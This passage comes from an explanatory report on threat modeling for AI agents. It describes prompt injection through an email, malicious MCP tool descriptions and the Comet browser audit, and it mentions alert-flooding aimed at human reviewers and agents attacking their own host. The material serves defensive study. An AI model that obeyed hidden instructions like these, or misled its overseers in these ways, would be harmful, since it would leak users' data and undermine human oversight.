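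The successful predictions also show less skill than they seem to, because prompt injection affected nearly every new interface that reads outside text. Since 2023, someone who predicted it for all such interfaces would have been right about plugins, computer use, MCP and browser agents without studying any of them. A skilled forecaster would have to do better than that, for example by naming an interface that attackers would ignore or an attack route that others had overlooked. Tool descriptions were such a route in 2024, and neither MCP's designers nor the best-known paper on the subject had named them.

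People are also more likely to remember warnings that came true. Nobody has counted how many warnings in the specifications and release notes of the past 30 years did not. A fair test would collect all the warnings from one period, including those about interfaces that later failed, and have people score them without knowing who wrote them. Until someone does this, the cases support only the conclusion that careful people can often tell which known attack class will reach a new interface, but overlook some of the routes it will take.

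### Failure to foresee and failure to act

The first MCP specification is the clearest failure to foresee an attack. It addressed dangerous tools and results, but apparently not dangerous tool descriptions. A better review might have caught the omission, since all the necessary facts were public.

In several other cases, people understood the danger and did little about it. Mozilla's developers rejected the 2002 report on transparent frames. Framework makers, who could leave the work to the developers using their tools, were slow to adopt Watkins's defense against CSRF. Better forecasts would not have helped in either case.

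Anthropic foresaw prompt injection in computer use and trained its model to resist it, but had no complete fix. It could delay the release, limit what the agent could do, or release the agent with a warning, and it chose a mixture of the last two. Whether that was a good decision depends on how much harm the company expected during the beta, not on how well it predicted the attack.

Many of the warnings also left security to people with less control over the design. The MCP specification said the protocol could not enforce its own security principles and left them to application developers, who often rely on users to approve each action. Anthropic addressed its precautions to developers, and Google asks both websites and agent builders to protect the user. Trail of Bits described how a user can end up approving whatever appears on the screen. Felt and colleagues had already objected to such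 an arrangement in 2011 and wanted the operating system or browser to enforce security instead.

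## Using the record in threat modeling before release

Threat modeling is a structured search for ways to attack a system. It works from design-level descriptions (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024, *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*), so a company can do it before release. That makes it the obvious place to apply lessons from attacks on older interfaces.

*Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) describes the process with four questions from the security engineer Adam Shostack. Designers ask what they are building, what can go wrong, what they will do about it, and whether they did a good enough job. Past attacks mostly help designers answer what can go wrong.

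### STRIDE, step by step

Microsoft developed STRIDE, a popular method whose name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat.

| Threat | Meaning | Example for Ana's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as another person or program | A stranger emails Ana as the supplier |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Someone alters the time of a meeting in her calendar |
| Repudiation | Denying an action | Ana denies accepting a meeting, and no log shows whether she or the agent did |
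| Information disclosure | Getting private data | The supplier learns all her appointments |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | Thousands of invitations keep the agent busy |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining access that is normally protected | The supplier gets the agent to use Ana's permissions for him |

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, divide the work into four steps:

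1. The analysts draw a diagram of how data moves through the system, and list their security assumptions.
2. They match each part of the diagram with the threats that apply to it. Outside parties are open to spoofing and repudiation. Stored data and data in transit are open to tampering, disclosure and denial of service. A running program is open to all six.
3. For each match, they go through a checklist of concrete threats and drop those that their assumptions rule out.
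4. They write down each remaining threat, often with a way to prevent or detect it.

A simple diagram of Ana's agent has ten parts. Ana and the supplier are outside parties, the agent is a program, and the mailbox and calendar are stored data. The other five are data flows: Ana's request, the supplier's message, the mail the agent reads, the calendar entries it reads, and its reply. That gives 31 matches (4 for the outside parties, 6 for the agent, 6 for the stored data and 15 for the flows), each with its own checklist.

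This analysis covers the effects of the supplier's hidden instruction under information disclosure and elevation of privilege. The cause is easier to overlook, because the supplier wrote the email himself and so hasn't tampered with it or posed as anyone else. An analyst who asks how the calendar could leak may think of stolen passwords and unencrypted connections, but will think of the email only if they know that a language model may follow instructions in it. Analysts can use STRIDE to decide where to look, but someone has to update the checklists as new attacks are found.

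### Methods made for agents

*Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) starts from the parts of an AI system that need protection, called assets. It defines eight types, including the model's inputs, outputs, training data and parameters. For each asset, the designer records which of nine capabilities an attacker could gain. Four are ways of reading the asset, four are ways of changing it, and one is blocking access to it.

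They call one of those capabilities "contribute," which means adding data to an asset without being able to read it. The supplier fully controls his own email, but the email is only part of what the model reads. He can't see Ana's request or her calendar, so he can only contribute to the input as a whole, but that is enough for prompt injection. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues apply the same reasoning to malicious descriptions of MCP tools.

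The designer then compares these capabilities with a collection of known attacks, each listed with the minimum an attacker needs to carry it out. When researchers publish a new attack, the designer adds it to the collection and repeats the comparison without analyzing the product again. This method is the best suited to forecasting of those described here, because designers can check an attack found in one company's product against another company's unreleased design.

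However, the eight types describe a model better than they describe an agent. When Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues analyzed an imaginary coding agent, they had to add assets such as its access to the command line and the user's code and credentials. For Ana's agent, a designer would have to add her authority to send mail.

Narajala and Narayan (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, instead use a list of nine threats called ATFAA. In their terms, the supplier's email is "reasoning path hijacking," which leads to "unauthorized action execution." If the agent saves the instruction, that is memory poisoning. The list also includes attacks on the people who supervise an agent, such as sending reviewers so many trivial alerts that they miss the important one.

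Narajala and Narayan rated the likelihood of seven of the nine threats as high or very high, so the ratings do little to help a designer decide what to fix first. Seven security and AI practitioners reviewed the list. Narajala and Narayan acknowledge that it is based mainly on theory, literature and expert opinion rather than on extensive attacks against working systems.

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category, A, to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents. It covers prompt injection, poisoned context, unsafe use of tools and subverted reasoning. Narajala and Narayan placed all nine of their threats in the original six categories. The choice probably matters little to a designer as long as the checklist includes prompt injection.

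ASTRIDE also automates the analysis. Several models examine a diagram of the system, and another model combines their findings. Bandara and colleagues trained the diagram-reading models on about 1,200 synthetic records. They report that one model found a single threat in a sample diagram before this training and three afterwards, but they don't report what share of threats the system gets right or misses.

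OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks, also has a project on agentic applications. According to Narajala and Narayan, the project identified three main areas of weakness: how agents plan and adapt, how they interact with memory and their surroundings, and how they use tools on their own. The supplier's email could involve all three. Narajala and Narayan thought OWASP's agent threat model was at an early stage and lacked unified advice on defenses, and they intend their own framework to fill that gap.

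| Method | Where the supplier's hidden instruction fits | Evidence its authors report |
|---|---|---|
| Asset-centered approach | Ability to contribute to the model's input | Worked examples |
| ATFAA | Reasoning path hijacking, then unauthorized action | Review by seven practitioners |
| ASTRIDE | Category A, as prompt injection | Sample outputs |

### How many threats people find

STRIDE has had more testing than the newer methods. Scandariato and colleagues observed 57 final-year master's students in computer science. Over two years, 41 students in ten teams analyzed a system for publishing digital newspapers that had no security features yet. In the third year, the other 16 analyzed a version with logins and access controls. Security experts compared the threats each team identified with the ones that actually applied.

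| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 4 |
| Share of reported threats that were correct | 81% | 76% |
| Share of applicable threats that teams missed | 64% | 69% |
| Correct threats found per hour, not counting time to document them | 1.8 | 0.5 |

Most of what the students reported was right, but they missed about two-thirds of the threats. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent more time didn't reliably find more, and the students seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

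Professionals might do better than these students, although many professionals get less training. Scandariato and colleagues gave the students three lectures of two and a half hours each, which covered STRIDE in depth, and cite a report that most practitioners at Microsoft had at most two hours of training in threat modeling.

The scoring rules limit what the study can show about forecasting. A threat counted as correct only if it matched an entry in STRIDE's checklists. A student who thought of a new attack would have lost points for it, and missing an attack that wasn't on the lists didn't count against a team. The study therefore measured how well people apply known threats to a new design. This is easier than predicting new kinds of attack, but the students still missed most of the known threats in the design.

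Threat modeling seemed to improve the students' designs. In the third year, the teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. At first they just assumed that users would log in somehow. Afterwards they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, protected transmission of login details, and sessions that expire. It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from STRIDE, because there were only four teams and no comparison group that reviewed its requirements a second time without it.

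There is little evidence for choosing one threat modeling technique over another. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in an industrial case study. Participants who considered risk from the start found twice as many high-priority threats, while those who left risk until the end found more minor ones and finished early. But the researchers found no difference in how productively or how soon the two groups discovered high-priority threats. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka, 2022) noted that earlier experiments had been inconclusive on some measures and left practitioners with little guidance.

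*The Battle for New York* (Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known field test of threat modeling, at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's computer systems. The researchers gave 25 staff members one hour of training, followed by individual sessions. After 30 days, 20 of them were using threat modeling regularly, though TechBeacon put the number at 23. Over 120 days, the defenses that participants designed blocked 541 intrusion attempts and stopped attempts to hijack five privileged accounts. The staff also found three server vulnerabilities.

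These results come from real work, unlike those of the student study. But there was no comparison group, and some of the 541 attempts might have failed anyway. The staff were also defending systems already in use and could see how attackers behaved, which the designers of a new interface can't do.

None of the three publications on methods for agents includes a comparable test. Researchers could run one by giving two groups the design of the same unreleased agent and having one group use STRIDE and the other a newer method. A year after release, they could compare each group's predicted attacks with the ones people had found. Unlike in the student study, a group would get credit for predicting an attack that was on no checklist.

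### The Comet audit

Perplexity had Trail of Bits test its Comet browser before launch, and the firm describes the work in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026). The testers used the firm's own threat modeling method, TRAIL, to guide their attacks, and found four prompt injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail account through the browser's assistant. They imitated security mechanisms, system instructions and user requests. Trail of Bits attributed the flaws to a failure to treat outside content as untrusted, and made five recommendations for anyone building such products.

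In August 2025, a month after the launch, Brave showed that hidden text could still hijack the browser, as Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Agentic Browser Security*. Brave was developing a competing agent and had an interest in its rivals' weaknesses, but the attack worked. In October, Perplexity's security team still called prompt injection "an unsolved problem across the industry," according to PPC Land.

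The audit had identified the right attack class before launch, but whatever Perplexity changed in response wasn't enough to stop Brave. The failure was due more to the limits of available defenses than to the forecast. It's also unclear how much TRAIL contributed, since by 2025 any competent tester would have tried prompt injection on a browser agent even without a threat model. TRAIL was probably more useful for showing which private data an attacker could reach, and by which route. Trail of Bits' four trust zones, published in January 2026, give designers a general way to trace such routes.

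Brave's findings on Comet may have helped OpenAI with Atlas, which it released two months after Brave's report. According to *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a page on a Brave researcher's website, OpenAI used several of Brave's security recommendations in that release. But early the following year, Atlas in agent mode was the only browser on which Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed an attack across websites.

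### The argument for planning ahead

The case for using past attacks in this way consists of two arguments. One is about which attacks to expect:

1. The same causes of attack recur from one interface to the next.
2. Designers know the relevant properties of a new interface before release.
3. They can therefore list the likely attack classes in advance.

The other is about when to expect them:

1. The usual delay between release and attack is known.
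2. Designers can therefore plan how much time they have to build defenses.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) provides new evidence that causes recur. It compares personal agents with operating systems, which have long had to keep programs apart and control what each may do. The language model corresponds to an untrusted user, the agent's software to the core of the operating system, and tools to the functions the user needs to do anything.

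They then tested OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. All four agents put trusted and untrusted data into the same context, although operating systems have long kept such data apart. All four also enforced file access limits at the same privilege level at which they processed input, so the check was no better protected than the part it was supposed to control. Pirch and colleagues concluded that established techniques could mitigate many of the flaws, but that some of what agents do is insecure by design.

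The comparison has a limit. An operating system can stop Ana's agent from opening a file it should never access, but it can't tell whose instructions the agent is following when it uses permissions she has granted.

People who look for old problems in new software tend to find them. The study is good evidence that known causes recur, but it can't show that no new ones will appear.

Designers usually know whether an interface reads text from outsiders, which permissions it holds and what it can do with them, but they may not know how every part works in practice. Microsoft, for example, broke the separation between customers in Cosmos DB notebooks by mistake.

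Agents also keep changing after release, as PromptArmor found with connectors. Pirch and colleagues point out that an agent's model chooses tools as it runs, so the same skill can lead to different actions with another model or task. Some agents can also install new skills or rewrite their own code. A threat model written at release may therefore be out of date within a few months, and designers would have to repeat the analysis whenever tools or permissions change.

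**The list of classes.** The first argument holds up fairly well for broad classes. Anyone designing an agent that reads mail, for example, should expect prompt injection. The argument is weaker for the routes an attack will take, since MCP's designers overlooked tool descriptions and the student teams missed most of the items on their checklists. Because those teams varied so much, a company would probably gain more if several small teams worked separately and combined their lists than if one team had more time.

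A complete list can also be too long to use. Scandariato and colleagues calculated that an exhaustive analysis of the students' diagrams would have produced 214 threats on average. At the students' pace, one analyst would have needed 7 to 26 working days. Designers have to rank the threats, and the record can help by showing which classes criminals have used and which, like clickjacking, they have mostly left alone.

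The second argument, about the timetable, fails at its first step because the delays before demonstrated attacks on agents vary too much, and only a couple of agent interfaces have a usable date for the first criminal activity. Delays were much longer on the older platforms, so including them in an average would lead designers to overestimate how much time they have. For a known attack class, the only safe assumption is that the attack will work on the day of release.

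A company can still plan in stages if it ties each stage to an event instead of a date. It could let an agent read mail at launch, but allow it to send mail without approval only after attacks in realistic tests succeed less often than an agreed rate. It could also decide which features to turn off if criminals start to exploit a similar product. Setting these rules before launch matters because a feature is harder to turn off once customers depend on it.

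Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, similarly propose thresholds that trigger a formal review or stronger safeguards when an agent gains a new ability, such as changing systems in active use, reaching outside services or creating further agents.

### Payments and agents that work with other agents

Payments and communication between agents are good candidates for this kind of review, because a mistake can cost money or spread from one agent to the next. The published frameworks cover both only briefly.

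Narajala and Narayan imagine an attacker planting contradictory criteria in financial documents that an agent checks. The agent then approves transactions that break the rules while giving reasons that sound consistent. Gekker and colleagues list financial transactions among the difficult cases for which researchers should build prototype permission systems. They also suggest letting an agent act provisionally and undoing the action if a person later refuses it. Undoing the action would work for a calendar entry, but a payment to a criminal may be impossible to recover.

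If Ana's agent pays a false invoice, Ana, her bank and the supplier may also disagree about who authorized the payment. This falls under repudiation in STRIDE. The students in Scandariato and colleagues' study were least accurate in that category, listing about as many wrong threats as right ones, so designers of payment features may need the most help with it.

The asset-centered approach applies to agents that communicate with each other. One agent's output becomes another's input, so an attacker who influences the first gains some influence over the second. Narajala and Narayan add that an attacker could steal keys or tokens to pose as a trusted agent, or could spread an attack across several agents so that the logs don't show which one was responsible.

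Having one agent check another is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Gekker and colleagues argue that agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots and fall for the same hostile text. Requiring two people to approve an action works because they tend to make different mistakes. If the supplier's email fools Ana's agent, it may well fool a second agent that reviews the reply.

In Tenet's attack through Sentry's agent, a coding agent trusted a suggestion that came from a stranger's error report. Apart from working demonstrations like this, there is little to base a forecast on. The frameworks describe plausible attacks on payments and on groups of agents but give no measured success rates.

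### The July 2026 research agenda

*AI Security Priorities* draws on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. Gekker and colleagues interviewed senior figures, then had 14 people refine and score proposals at a workshop. Seven others judged how hard each would be to carry out. Four of the resulting priorities concern agents.

| Priority | Rank | Examples of proposed work |
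|---|---|---|
| Permissions for agents | 3rd in importance | Temporary identities with permissions for one task; a catalog of failures in early use |
| Formal verification | 9th in importance | Mathematical proof that an agent can't send out more than a set amount of data |
| Risk management | 10th in importance, 4th in cost-effectiveness | Tests in simulated settings; monitoring after release |
| Threat modeling of AI that attacks its own host | 5th in cost-effectiveness | A catalog of possible attacks; standard tests of resistance to manipulation |

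The rankings reflect the judgment of a small group, and some authors have a commercial interest in the results. Several work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies, and one co-founded a company that makes monitoring tools for agents. The paper discloses these interests, and independent reviewers checked whether they had influenced the recommendations.

The work on permissions seems the most useful for Ana. Her agent has access to everything in her mailbox and calendar. If it had a temporary identity for the supplier's request, it could see only that message and her free times, and it would lose that access after replying. The hidden instruction could still fool the model, but the agent would have no list of appointments to disclose. Gekker and colleagues also want approval requests to be quick for people to understand.

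The threat modeling priority concerns how an agent could attack the systems that run it, whether on an insider's orders, because of a prompt injection or under another AI's direction. Most of the attacks on Ana involved a different danger. Gekker and colleagues want machine learning researchers and security specialists to do this work together. They expect today's threat models to become outdated as AI improves, and recommend planning regular revisions.

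Better sharing of information about incidents, their second most important priority overall, could improve the timetable more than any of their four priorities on agents. Often only the victim and the company whose product the victim used know about a criminal attack. If companies reported when they first saw each attack class used against customers, and how many customers had the interface at the time, researchers could begin to measure the delays that designers would need to know for planning.
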